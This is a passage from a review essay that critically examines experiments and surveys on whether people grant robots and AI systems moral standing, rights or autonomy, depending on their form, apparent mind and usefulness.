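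The differences showed up mainly in people's reasons. Among those who saw Spider, both low and high scorers mostly treated it as a machine that belonged to somebody. Low scorers tended to dismiss the moral question or wonder how the robot would walk with fewer legs. High scorers more often explained why morality didn't apply, and a few admitted to feeling sad anyway. Both groups generally rejected special legal protection because they thought property law already covered the robot.

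Low scorers who saw Twofoot or Humanoid were often uncomfortable, and they criticised the character of the people who kicked the robots. About 40% of them supported some form of legal protection for robots and 60% opposed it. High scorers reacted most strongly, with anger and sorrow. Many said robots should have protection only in the future, if they become sentient or once they live in our homes as members of the family.

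Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's form determines whether people extend moral concern to it, while their moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. This fits the written answers, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the videos differed in much more than the robot's form. Pulling legs off a machine one at a time can look like an engineering test, and several participants took it for one, whereas laughing at a robot while kicking it looks like bullying. If the person in the Spider video had laughed, participants might have been as angry as they were about the kicking. With only one robot at each level of human-likeness, the experiment can't separate the effect of form from the effect of everything else in the clip.

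The 2025 paper calls the Unitree robot fully humanoid in its methods but "animal-like" and "four-legged" in its discussion of the answers. The 2026 paper identifies it as the humanoid G1, which is consistent with some participants' remarks that it resembled a human. The earlier paper's claim that the robot's animal-like form prompted people to propose animal-style rights therefore deserves little weight.

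Many of the objections also don't grant the robot moral standing. Participants who think that someone who bullies a machine might bully a child are worried about the child. Kant made the same argument about cruelty to animals, and it would apply even if it were impossible to wrong a robot. Other participants felt sorry for the robot itself. One who saw Humanoid thought it should be able to defend itself, which is about as close as the published answers come to supporting self-determination.

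### Separating looks from behaviour

Robots that look human usually behave more like humans too, so it helps to study robots that do only one of these. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, used two Boston Dynamics robots, the humanoid Atlas and Spot, which looks like a headless dog but can open doors. They showed each of 160 people one of five online videos. Atlas and Spot each appeared in two videos, one demonstrating the robot's abilities and one showing a person harming it, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick during a task. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner operating unharmed.

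People thought Spot more conscious than Atlas when nobody was hurting either robot. But when somebody did hurt them, people thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection. They also judged harming Atlas more severely, rating it 3.13, compared with 3.91 for Spot, on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). Küster and colleagues suggest that unexpectedly human abilities do more than a human appearance to make a robot seem to have a mind, but that a human appearance attracts more compassion.

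That is plausible, but the study only partly supports it. The researchers didn't show Atlas and Spot doing the same things, so they could not separate the effect of what Spot did from the effect of how it looked. People also readily credit dogs with emotions, and may do the same for a dog-shaped robot whether or not it can open a door. The difference in how wrong the harm seemed is also fragile, because it comes from about 65 people and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for participants' gender.

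The Roomba comparison concerned attitudes to robots and AI in general. Küster and colleagues found that people associated robots with more discomfort after watching the robot dog Spot (4.64 out of 9) or the humanoid Atlas (4.22) than after watching the Roomba (3.13). They were also more hopeful about AI after watching Spot or Atlas. Atlas didn't stand out from Spot on either measure, so human shape can't have been the main cause. Novelty and ability are likelier explanations, since participants were most familiar with the Roomba.

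Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, varied a robot's appearance and autonomy separately without changing its behaviour. Their 99 participants, all American undergraduates, watched a video of a student chatting with a robot about its abilities and about college football. Half saw the humanoid Nao, and the others saw PeopleBot, a machine about five feet tall with cameras, speakers and grippers but no human form. Both videos used the same script and voice. Beforehand, an experimenter told half of each group that the robot acted on its own and the other half that a person was controlling it from another room.

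Students ranked human traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", as more applicable to PeopleBot than to Nao. They also ascribed more human social traits, both pleasant and unpleasant, to the robot when they believed a person was controlling it. Both results were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The effect of autonomy did not depend on the robot's shape.

Crowell and colleagues suspect that Nao, at less than two feet tall, looked like a toy. Belpaeme raised the same problem about ABOT, which bases its scores on photographs. Nao's human-likeness score there is much higher than its size might suggest to someone in the same room.

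The way the traits were measured may offer a simpler explanation. Students had to rank 14 adjectives from most to least applicable, and seven of these described behaviour, such as "agile" and "energetic". The ranks always add up to 105, so any robot that scores higher on behavioural traits must score lower on human ones. Nao may just have looked more agile because it has arms and legs. On a separate checklist, where students could mark each adjective true or false independently, appearance made no significant difference to the human traits. Students also rated Nao as more expressive than PeopleBot. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a human shape makes robots seem less human.

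The autonomy result came from the checklist, so the ranking problem doesn't affect it. Crowell and colleagues think the students were describing the hidden operator. If so, their result is compatible with Ladak and colleagues' finding that autonomy makes harm seem worse. A remote-controlled robot can seem friendly because a friendly person is operating it, but smashing the robot doesn't hurt that person.

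### Do different questions explain the different answers?

The studies measured quite different things:

| Study | What participants judged | Result for the more human-looking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | Which being it is more wrong to harm | More wrong to harm |
| Yang and colleagues | Their own anger at mistreatment | More anger than for Spider |
| Küster and colleagues | How conscious the robot is | Less conscious than Spot, if unharmed |
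| Küster and colleagues | Whether it deserves protection | More deserving than Spot, if harmed |
| Crowell and colleagues | Which traits apply to the robot | Human traits ranked lower than for PeopleBot |

Differences in what participants were asked explain a good part of the disagreement. A human shape increased concern in all three studies that asked about harm or protection, while the contrary results came from questions about what the robot is like. Küster and colleagues found both patterns within one group of participants, so differences between samples can't be the only cause.

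However, *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, presented at a Hawaii conference in 2025, did measure moral patiency, and found that people's answers were largely the same for human-shaped, animal-shaped and machine-shaped robots. The choice of question therefore cannot explain that result. One possible reason is that Ladak and colleagues made people choose between two beings side by side, which draws attention to any difference between them. Another is that a human shape may matter mostly when people see someone attacking the robot. Küster and colleagues found no clear difference in how much protection people thought Atlas and Spot deserved when both were unharmed, whereas everyone in Yang and colleagues' experiment watched an attack.

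The conference paper also reports an exception that bears more directly on independence. People were most inclined to endorse making robots "free-by-design" when the robot was human-shaped. The researchers suggest that people may want a machine resembling themselves to have the things they value, such as liberty. Several other results showed no difference, so this one could be a fluke, and "free-by-design" might mean anything from working unsupervised to having a right to refuse orders. Still, it is a rare case where a human form made people more favourable to a robot's freedom and not just more reluctant to see it hurt.

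Making a robot look completely human doesn't remove people's reservations. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism*, people saw photographs of humans, but the researchers told some of them that the person was an advanced robot. People rated their expected comfort with meeting the human at 7.01 out of 10 and the supposed robot at 5.67, although the pictures were the same. Imperfect robots like today's scored 4.30, so looking human closed only about half of the gap between present-day robots and humans.

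Another experiment in the paper asked people to imagine a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human, and to rate their agreement with four statements about how to treat it. One statement, close to self-determination, was that it would be wrong to override the robot's choices or make it act against its will. The other three concerned harming the robot, letting it die and exploiting it. Average agreement across the four was 51 out of 100 when participants read nothing about the robot's work or death. The paper gives no separate figure for the statement about autonomy, so agreement with it may have been higher or lower than this average.

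## How does seeing a mind in a robot affect what people think it is owed?

People may protect human-like robots because a face or a voice leads them to see a mind in the robot, and if that mind seems able to feel, they want to protect it. Suppose the grandson raises his hammer at a care robot that has a face. His grandmother may imagine that the robot is frightened and object for its sake, whereas a white cylinder would give her less reason to imagine fear. Experiments support both steps of this explanation to some extent. They also show that how people treat a robot can change how much mind they see in it.

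### Feeling, planning and the capacities in between

The explanation relies on the distinction between experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). This distinction comes from online surveys reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, an adult woman, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered a single question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen surveys concerned mental capacities, and six concerned personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The 2,040 participants completed 2,399 surveys.

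Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and used factor analysis to see which capacities went together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, formed the experience dimension, and seven, including self-control, memory and planning, formed the agency dimension. God scored high on agency but low on experience. Respondents had been told that the robot Kismet picks up people's social signals and responds with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) report in *Robots with Display Screens* that people still saw very little experience in Kismet and only moderate agency. The character with the most similar scores to Kismet's on the two dimensions was the dead woman.

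The more experience a character seemed to have, the more painful people said it would be to harm it (*r* = 0.85). The correlation with agency was much weaker (0.26). Judgments that a character deserved punishment for causing someone's death correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Gray and colleagues concluded that people connect experience with being a moral patient, and therefore with rights, and agency with being a moral agent, and therefore with responsibility. If they are right, people will be more inclined to protect the care robot if it seems able to feel, and to blame it for harm if it seems able to plan.

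The conclusion about rights goes well beyond the question, which asked how painful the harm would be *for the respondent*. Many people would find it painful to smash their grandfather's watch, even though a watch can't be wronged. Each correlation is also based on only 13 characters, one of which was a robot. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.26.

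The two dimensions also overlap a good deal. Consciousness had a loading of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so it could almost as easily have been grouped with agency. Later researchers have found between three and five dimensions. For example, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, asked 429 people about a robot's capacities and at first found three groups, the third of which combined morality with understanding emotions. When they then set the software to find two groups, the result was close to the original division.

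This third group may matter a lot for robots. A machine can recognise that someone is upset, or act on moral judgements, without seeming to feel anything itself. In the 2007 survey, both capacities counted as agency, which should have little to do with protection. Yet in Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment, acting on moral judgements had the largest effect of any feature on how wrong it seemed to harm a machine, and recognising emotions had the third largest. Seeming to feel is probably one of several ways a robot can gain people's concern.

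### From a face to a mind

Broadbent and colleagues tested the first link with PeopleBot, the wheeled robot that Crowell and colleagues also used. The robot took the blood pressure of 30 university students and staff three times each. Its screen showed an animated human face, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes, or only the words "healthcare robot". On average, people rated the robot's human-likeness at 49 out of 100 with the human face, 39 with the silver face and 22 with no face.

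People saw more agency and more experience in the robot when it had either face than when it had none. The differences between the human face and the silver one were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a face makes people see more mind than a screen of text does, but not Broadbent and colleagues' stronger conclusion that people see more mind in a robot the more human its face display is. With only 30 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between the two faces. Participants also met all three versions and knew that the researchers wanted to find out which one people preferred, which may have encouraged them to look for contrasts.

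A robot's behaviour might matter as well as its face. Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, varied both. They blended photographs of a man and a robot's head into two faces, one 80% human and the other 20% human. Sixty-three students first rated, on an eight-point scale, whether each face had a mind. The more human face averaged 6.18 and the more robotic one 3.14.

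The students then did a task in which the face looked left or right and a letter appeared on one side of the screen, which they had to identify as fast as they could. For about half of the students, the face looked towards the letter 80% of the time. For the rest, it did so 50% of the time, so its gaze was useless as a clue. Students who saw the reliable gaze followed it more. They were 26 milliseconds faster when the face looked towards the letter than when it looked the other way, compared with 15 milliseconds for students who saw the unreliable gaze. But reliability did not significantly affect how much mind students saw in the face, and the face's appearance did not significantly affect how closely they followed its gaze.

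Behaviour may still affect how much mind people see in a robot. The only behaviour in this experiment was where a picture's eyes pointed, and a robot that flinches or apologises might seem much more like it has a mind. People also have a reason to follow a reliable gaze whether or not there is a mind behind it, because it helps them find the letter.

The first impression also weakened. When the students rated the faces again after the task, the gap had shrunk from 3.0 points to 1.7, mostly because ratings of the more human face fell. Abubshait and Wiese suspect that its mechanical eye movements disappointed people who had expected something more lifelike. If so, the large effects found with photographs may overstate how much mind people would see in the same robot after living with it for a week. A robot's purpose may matter too. *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus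 Social Function* (2018) reports that people see more feeling in robots with social value.

### From feeling to protection

Evidence for the second link comes from moral dilemmas. In 2019 the psychologists Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, explains that participants first read either a neutral story about the robot or one that gave it human attributes.

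Participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice a robot that looked human or that the story had humanised. A second experiment compared a story in which the robot had feelings with one in which it acted on its own initiative. Participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot after reading the story about feelings, as one would expect from the 2007 survey. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), published by LMU, the Munich university where Paulus works, reports that many participants who read about the robot's emotions were prepared to sacrifice the injured humans instead, but it doesn't give a figure.

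We can learn more about moral standing from these dilemmas than from most survey questions. Someone who objects to the grandson's hammer may be thinking of the cost of a new robot, but hardly anybody would let injured people die to save someone else's property. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, finds the results alarming for the same reason, and warns that a person who hesitated to sacrifice a robot in real life could be committing a crime by failing to save a human. That worry may be premature, because participants face no consequences for sparing an imaginary robot at the expense of imaginary people.

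The stories could also have had their effect by making the robot likeable, rather than by making it seem able to feel. LMU mentions that some of them showed the robot as compassionate, which would do both. But feelings can also make a robot unsettling, as *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012) argues.

Even when people suppose that a machine can feel, they limit what they would give it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The questions were about AI in general, not robots. The survey defined subjective experience as the capacity to see, hear and feel things, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. Respondents then said how people should treat an AI system that they were confident had this capacity.

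In both groups, a strong majority agreed that such a system should have responsibilities, such as being honest and answering for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved protections, such as respect and the kind of care people give to pets. They were least willing to grant it autonomy (presumably something like self-determination), civil and political rights, or "computing rights" such as energy and updates. Both groups were largely divided on whether its welfare deserves protection for its own sake.

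This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the 2007 survey. Respondents had to suppose that the AI had experience, which should have earned it rights, yet they agreed most strongly that it had responsibilities. Perhaps they assumed that an AI capable of feeling would also be good at planning. They might also want any powerful machine to be honest, whatever it feels. Fear may play a part too, because 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed.

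Energy and updates were among the better-supported rights in De Graaf and colleagues' survey, but in the 2024 survey, 49% of the public and 35% of the AI researchers supported computing rights. People may see updates as routine maintenance for a robot, but more as a way of gaining power for an AI with a mind of its own. Overall, supposing that a machine can feel seems to strengthen the case for protecting it more than the case for letting it make its own decisions.

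### When treatment comes first

So far the assumption has been that people see a mind in a robot and then decide how to treat it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, investigated the reverse. They asked 129 people in Japan, mostly students' age, to imagine visiting a relative who owned HK-12, a human-like robot that did the housework and played with the children. The robot had broken down and was waving its arms about uselessly. Participants read one of four endings:

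- they worried about HK-12 and repaired it with a screwdriver
- they moved it to the next room
- their relative worried about it and repaired it
- their relative moved it to the next room

People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than did people who imagined moving it. They also agreed more with statements such as "It is morally wrong to harm HK-12" and were more reluctant to throw it away. These differences did not appear when people imagined a relative doing the repair.

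Tanibe and colleagues explain the result with the theory of dyadic completion, according to which people expect a moral act to have two parties, one who does good or harm and one who receives it. People who have just used a screwdriver to help HK-12 therefore assume that someone benefited, and so are inclined to think that HK-12 enjoyed the help.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Pleasure was just one of the capacities the researchers measured, and the effect on experience as a whole could be due to chance (*p* = 0.087). The endings also differed in more than kindness, since only the repair versions mentioned worry, which hints that HK-12 is the kind of thing people worry about, and only they left the family with a working robot. These differences can't easily explain the whole result, though, because the relative's repair also included them and had no effect.

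Cruelty can have a similar effect. Wieringa and colleagues ran two close replications of a 2013 experiment, with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about George, a social robot whose caretaker either regularly oiled its circuits or regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. In both replications, people who read about the stabbing thought George more capable of feeling pain. The researchers expected a bigger effect when George could detect and simulate emotions, but found no evidence of one.

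Everyone in the study by Yang and colleagues watched somebody mistreat a robot. The mistreatment itself may have led participants to see more mind in the robots than they otherwise would have, which makes the experiments on attacks harder to interpret.

Wieringa and colleagues also report an effect in the other direction. Among people who rated George's capacity for pain the same, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in it overall. The researchers infer that harm also leads people to dehumanise a robot, perhaps as they might a human victim. But the same pattern could appear without dehumanisation. If two participants both rate George's capacity for pain at 4 out of 7, one after reading about the stabbing and the other after reading about oil, the second reached that rating without a stabbing to prompt it. She is therefore probably readier to see minds in machines generally,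 and likely to rate George higher on joy and pride too. Comparing people with equal pain ratings thus makes the stabbing appear to lower perceived mind, even if it only raised perceived pain.

### Which comes first, the mind or the concern?

If how people treat a robot affects how much mind they see in it, a correlation between perceived mind and moral concern is weak evidence that perceiving a mind causes the concern. In De Graaf and colleagues' survey, for example, the belief that robots will have feelings was the best predictor of the middle group's support for sociopolitical rights. These people may support rights because they expect robots to have feelings, or they may find it easier to expect this because they already feel protective of robots. The correlations in the 2007 survey have the same problem.

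Tanibe and colleagues tried to show the order of events with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable transmits the effect of another. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Imagining helping HK-12 raised its perceived capacity for pleasure.
2. People who saw more capacity for pleasure granted HK-12 more moral rights.
3. Once the analysis took perceived pleasure into account, helping had no significant effect of its own on rights.

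The researchers conclude that helping a robot makes people see a mind in it, which in turn makes them grant it rights. But the experiment randomised only whether people helped. The link between seeing a mind and granting rights is a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire. The results could look much the same if people who helped HK-12 first decided that it would be wrong to throw it away, and then concluded that it must be able to enjoy things.

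The sacrifice dilemmas are more convincing on this point because Nijssen and colleagues decided which participants read about a robot with feelings, so a participant's wish to save the robot can't explain why they read that story. This is reasonable evidence that describing a robot as having feelings makes people more protective of it, but there is less evidence that this is the main reason people care about robots in everyday life.

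The effect may well run in both directions at once. The grandmother might look after her care robot because it seems to have feelings, and see more feelings in it because she looks after it. If so, a survey of people who have never owned a robot could underestimate how much they would care about one after living with it for a year.

### Do people mean it literally?

The grandmother says that the robot is afraid of the hammer. Does she believe it? Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, distinguishes several things that a person in her position might think:

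- *Realism*: the robot really is afraid.
- *Reductionism*: something non-mental makes the sentence true, such as a sensor that triggers a retreat.
- *Fictionalism*: the robot is afraid only within a story, as Hamlet is sad.
- *Eliminativism*: the robot has no mental states.
- *Agnosticism*: she has no belief either way.

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision rather than a belief. An instrumentalist says a robot is afraid because doing so helps her predict that it will back away.

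Some researchers say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking any view on whether those states are real. Datteri disagrees. He argues that to attribute fear to a robot is to believe that it is afraid, and that people can speak non-literally but can't believe non-literally. This is partly a disagreement about the word "attribute", and researchers could settle it by choosing another word. His more important point is that questionnaires record what people say, and researchers often infer too quickly that people believe it. The same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind after thinking about it.

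Some evidence suggests that many people in experiments do not mean it fully literally when they attribute a mind to a robot. Abubshait and Wiese doubt the ratings they collected, and suggest that students were judging how similar each face looked to things that have minds. In a pretest by Wieringa and colleagues, 75 people rated the robot George's capacity for feelings and emotions. Describing George as able to detect and show happiness, surprise and fear raised the average rating from 1.48 to 3.25 out of 7, a large increase that still left it below the midpoint.

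In the dilemmas about sacrifice, when the story says a robot feels pain, a participant can accept this for the sake of the story. Her answer then shows what she thinks people owe to a robot that feels, even if she believes no such robot exists.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about belief more directly, by having people estimate the probability that AI systems would have subjective experience by each of several dates, and the probability that they never would. The table shows the median answers.

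| | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The two groups gave similar forecasts, although the public put a higher probability on "never". The averages for 2024 were 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, well above the medians, because a minority in each group gave much higher probabilities. Only 6.2% of the invited AI researchers took part, so the respondents may not represent their field. People's estimates may also have risen since May 2024, because AI has advanced a great deal since then.

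Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among the researchers. Most people therefore don't require certainty, but the public's median estimate of the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 is far below its 67% threshold. Someone who applied that threshold to that estimate would give today's machines no moral consideration for their own sake, even if seeing a robot hit with a hammer upset them.

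## Does usefulness earn a robot more standing, or keep it a tool?

People who doubt that a robot feels anything may still have good reason to protect it if it is useful to them. The grandmother relies on her care robot for her pills and for company, so she would presumably try to stop the hammer whatever she thought about the robot's mind. This suggests that the more useful a robot is, the more standing people will give it. But the opposite is also plausible, because a thing that exists to serve us is a tool, and people don't usually worry about wronging their tools.

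Dairy farming suggests that both predictions could be partly right. Farmers feed and house their cows and call the vet when they are ill, but many also send a cow to slaughter once she stops giving enough milk. Her usefulness earns her a lot of protection, but not purely for her own sake. To know whether usefulness gives a robot moral standing, we need to know why people protect useful robots.

Respondents to De Graaf and colleagues' survey found convenience among the less convincing reasons to give robots rights. But a robot's usefulness, like its human-like looks, might still sway people who don't accept usefulness as a reason.

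### How purpose changes the mind people see

The main evidence comes from *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (2018), by the psychologists Xijing Wang and Eva Krumhuber. Its four experiments compared robots' social value (support and companionship) with their economic value (profits for companies).

In Study 1A, 151 people in libraries and cafés in central London read short descriptions of four robots, such as one that could quickly learn movements by watching a demonstrator. About a third also read that the robots had social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company. Another third read that they had economic jobs, such as guiding customers around a shop, and the rest read nothing about jobs. Everyone then rated the robots from 0 to 100 on emotion (such as having feelings) and cognition (self-control, analytical thinking and rationality). These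 two ratings correspond roughly to experience and agency.

The average emotion rating was 25.9 for robots with social jobs, 13.5 for those with economic jobs and 11.6 for those with no stated job. Cognition ratings hardly varied, at 68.3, 68.5 and 64.6 respectively. A social job roughly doubled the emotion people saw in a robot, but the rating was still only a quarter of the way up the scale.

Participants may have been responding to the abilities each job requires, since keeping a lonely person company takes more tact than pointing out the right shelf. Study 1B avoided this problem by not mentioning jobs. Fifty people rated three robots. They read that analysts expected the first to be of profound social value and the second to be of profound economic value, while the third had no stated value. Emotion ratings were 27.3 for the socially valuable robot, 17.1 for the economically valuable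 one and 18.8 for the third. Cognition ratings were all between 56 and 58.

In both studies, participants saw robots with economic value much as they saw robots with no stated value. Wang and Krumhuber infer that people assume robots serve economic purposes unless told otherwise. Their pilot test supports this, since 56 other people rated even the robots with social jobs higher on economic value (67.3) than on social value (59.5). Study 1A therefore compared robots that seemed useful both economically and socially with robots that seemed useful mainly in one of these ways.

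Study 2 tested what happens when a robot has little value. Its 172 participants viewed pictures online of three robots' heads and shoulders. Half read about the robots' social value and half about their economic value. Each person saw one robot with high value, one with low value and one with no description, and the researchers rotated the descriptions among the pictures so that looks couldn't explain the results.

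High social value raised the emotion rating to 36.9, compared with 26.9 for low social value and 24.7 for no description. Economic value did not significantly affect the emotion rating, but low economic value reduced the cognition rating to 51.3, from 60.1 with no description. High economic value left the cognition rating nearly unchanged at 59.1. People apparently expect a robot to make money, and think it a bit less clever if it doesn't.

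People did not see less feeling in the profitable robots than in the ones with no description. This counts against a simple version of the tool prediction, in which being profitable makes a robot seem like a mere instrument. But if people already think of robots as tools, calling one a tool can't change their view much.

Research on chatbots has produced a similar result. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a short video that presented large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as either machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video rated the models' emotional capacities at 2.15 out of 7, compared with 1.62 for everyone else, and their cognitive capacities at 5.00, compared with 4.47. The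 companion video had a similar effect on another 604 people nine months later, in August 2025.

The tool video had no clear effect on how much mind people saw in the models, but people who watched it trusted the models more (4.77) than people who watched the companion video (4.31). People may therefore trust something more as a tool while seeing more of a mind in it as a companion. However, Chen and colleagues didn't ask about moral standing or robots.

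### Which robot would people sacrifice?

Wang and Krumhuber asked about harm only in Study 3. They had 110 online participants imagine that a laboratory was about to generate an electromagnetic wave. Participants could protect three of four robots by moving them to a shielded room, but the fourth would receive a shock. They rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot, and how much pain and sadness it would feel, on scales from 0 to 7.

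| Robot's value | Perceived feeling | Willingness to sacrifice it |
|---|---|---|
| High social | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| High economic | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low social | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| Low economic | 2.35 | 5.45 |

People thought the robot with high social value was the most able to feel, and they were least willing to sacrifice it. Wang and Krumhuber conclude that social value gives a robot rights as a moral patient because it makes the robot seem able to feel.

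This explanation fits the other three robots poorly. People saw no more feeling in the robot with high economic value than in the one with low economic value, yet they were 1.85 points less willing to sacrifice it. A belief that it would suffer more can't explain this greater reluctance. The effect of economic value was about 70% as large as that of social value, for which the difference between high and low was 2.61 points.

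How much value a robot had also mattered much more than whether that value was social or economic. Willingness to sacrifice averaged about 3.3 for the two high-value robots and 5.5 for the two low-value ones, a gap of 2.2 points. The gap between the robot with high social value and the one with high economic value was only 0.65 points.

Even that 0.65 may have little to do with the robots' feelings. Participants read that the social robot would benefit "human society" and the economic one "the corporate world". Someone who thought neither robot could feel anything might still rather help lonely people than shareholders.

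Wang and Krumhuber also report a correlation of −0.331 between perceived feeling and willingness to sacrifice a robot (about 11% of the variation). They calculated it from 440 pairs of ratings, four from each person. Describing a robot as having high social value changed both ratings, which could produce a correlation even if perceiving feeling in a robot did not make people less willing to sacrifice it.

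The scenario also encouraged people to think about value, because one robot had to receive the shock and participants knew almost nothing else about the robots. If a gallery were on fire and you could carry out three of its four paintings, you would probably leave the least valuable one behind, but you could do so without believing that paintings have moral standing.

### Protecting property or granting moral standing?

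Interviews show that researchers can easily mistake concern about property for concern about the robot. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, analysed interviews with 65 people in Glasgow who had each spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid 120 centimetres tall. Pepper pretended to play the saxophone and helped them make a shopping list. An experimenter then handed them a mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head, but stopped them once they stood up to do it.

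Earlier researchers had suggested that people who hesitate to hit a robot feel empathy for it. Some of the people in Glasgow described a connection with Pepper, but others hesitated because they were worried about the cost, still taking in the instruction or influenced by the experimenter's authority. Cost came up even though the experimenter had said that Pepper would break safely and be easy to repair. The length of a person's hesitation therefore doesn't show whether they felt empathy for the robot.

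The ratings in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* are harder to explain by cost alone. In that study, 975 US adults rated real AI systems and other things on how wrong it would be to harm them and how much moral concern they deserved. Of the 14 AI systems, Jennie, a robot puppy designed for companionship, had the highest average (35.9 out of 100). The Roomba vacuum cleaner had the lowest (18.4), not significantly different from a hard drive. Jennie scored higher than a self-driving Tesla, which presumably costs far more. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been thinking about property damage, but a further analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain their findings.

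Jennie's high score doesn't by itself show that a social purpose earns a robot standing, because Jennie also looks like a puppy. The chatbots make a better comparison because none has a physical body. Replika is for companionship, Wysa supports people's mental health, and ChatGPT is for general use. People saw slightly more feeling in Replika than in ChatGPT, but their moral concern for the three chatbots did not differ significantly. Jennie's lifelike body therefore probably mattered at least as much as its purpose.

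Ladak and colleagues isolated the effect of purpose better because their conjoint experiment assigned it at random. Participants chose which of two beings was more wrong to harm. Compared with social companionship, working for a business reduced the chance that a being was chosen by 9.9 percentage points, providing entertainment by 11.5 and serving as a subject of scientific experiments by 8.2. The three confidence intervals overlap considerably.

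Working for a business, the most obviously economic of these three purposes, gave a being no clear advantage or disadvantage relative to the other two. The first prediction would suggest an advantage, while a disadvantage would be expected if profitable work marked the being as a tool. Companionship stood out instead. However, Ladak and colleagues varied a being's purpose but not how well it served that purpose. Study 3, in which the amount of value mattered most, varied both.

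#### Do people who trust a robot also care about it?

The Attitudinal Stances towards Social Robots (ASOR) questionnaire seems to offer another way to separate usefulness from standing. Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024), in *Attitudes towards Social Robots (ASOR)*, explain that the questionnaire's makers tested 37 questions on 339 people and kept 25. Factor analysis sorted these into three groups, which the makers named mental capacities, socio-practical capacities and socio-moral status. If practical capacities and moral status are separate, people might think a robot is competent without believing it can be wronged.

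The group names are misleading, though. The questions on "socio-moral status" include whether you would store the robot in a broom cupboard, feel embarrassed if people saw you hugging it, or be afraid of it. The question closest to moral standing, whether it matters how people treat the robot, is in the group on mental capacities.

Dobrosovestnova and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 202 people who had each watched a video of one of four robots. The original three groups didn't reappear. The questions on socio-moral status also had a reliability of only 0.56, so answers to them were not very consistent with one another.

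Two other questions did form a group in the new data: whether it matters how people treat the robot, and whether participants would feel sorry for it if they saw others kick it or speak badly to it. Three questions about the quality of the robot's advice and information formed a separate group. This is some evidence that trusting a robot differs from caring about it. But the researchers' method forces the groups to be uncorrelated, so the result can't show whether people who trust a robot more also tend to care about it more. Trust is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a robot can be very useful without giving any advice.

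One of the four robots was a Starship delivery robot, and the other three were social robots. The delivery robot averaged 1.90 out of 4 for mental capacities, and the social robots' averages ranged from 1.97 to 2.10. The largest gap between the delivery robot and a social robot is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.7 for the gap in perceived emotion between social and economic robots in Study 1A. A robot's purpose may matter less when people can watch what it does. In the video, the delivery robot behaved fairly sociably, asking a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing and then thanking them.

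#### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could test whether usefulness earns a robot standing by removing the loss that its destruction would cause. For example, Wang and Krumhuber could have told participants that an identical replacement for each robot was immediately available for free. If people had spared the valuable robots only to avoid waste, they should then be as willing to sacrifice them as useless ones. If they thought a useful robot deserved protection for its own sake, they should still be more reluctant to sacrifice it.

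Another version could describe an obsolete robot that had done twenty years of good work. Nobody would lose anything by destroying it, so if people were more reluctant to sacrifice it than an obsolete robot that had never been useful, their reluctance would look like gratitude. It is hard to be grateful to something without thinking you owe it something. Researchers could also add an ordinary machine of equal value, such as a hospital scanner, to see how much of the protection is specific to robots.

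### Does independence make a robot seem more useful?

Usefulness might affect people's willingness to grant a robot operational autonomy more directly than their willingness to grant it moral standing. A robot vacuum that needs constant supervision doesn't save any time, so people might accept a robot's independence because it makes the robot more useful.

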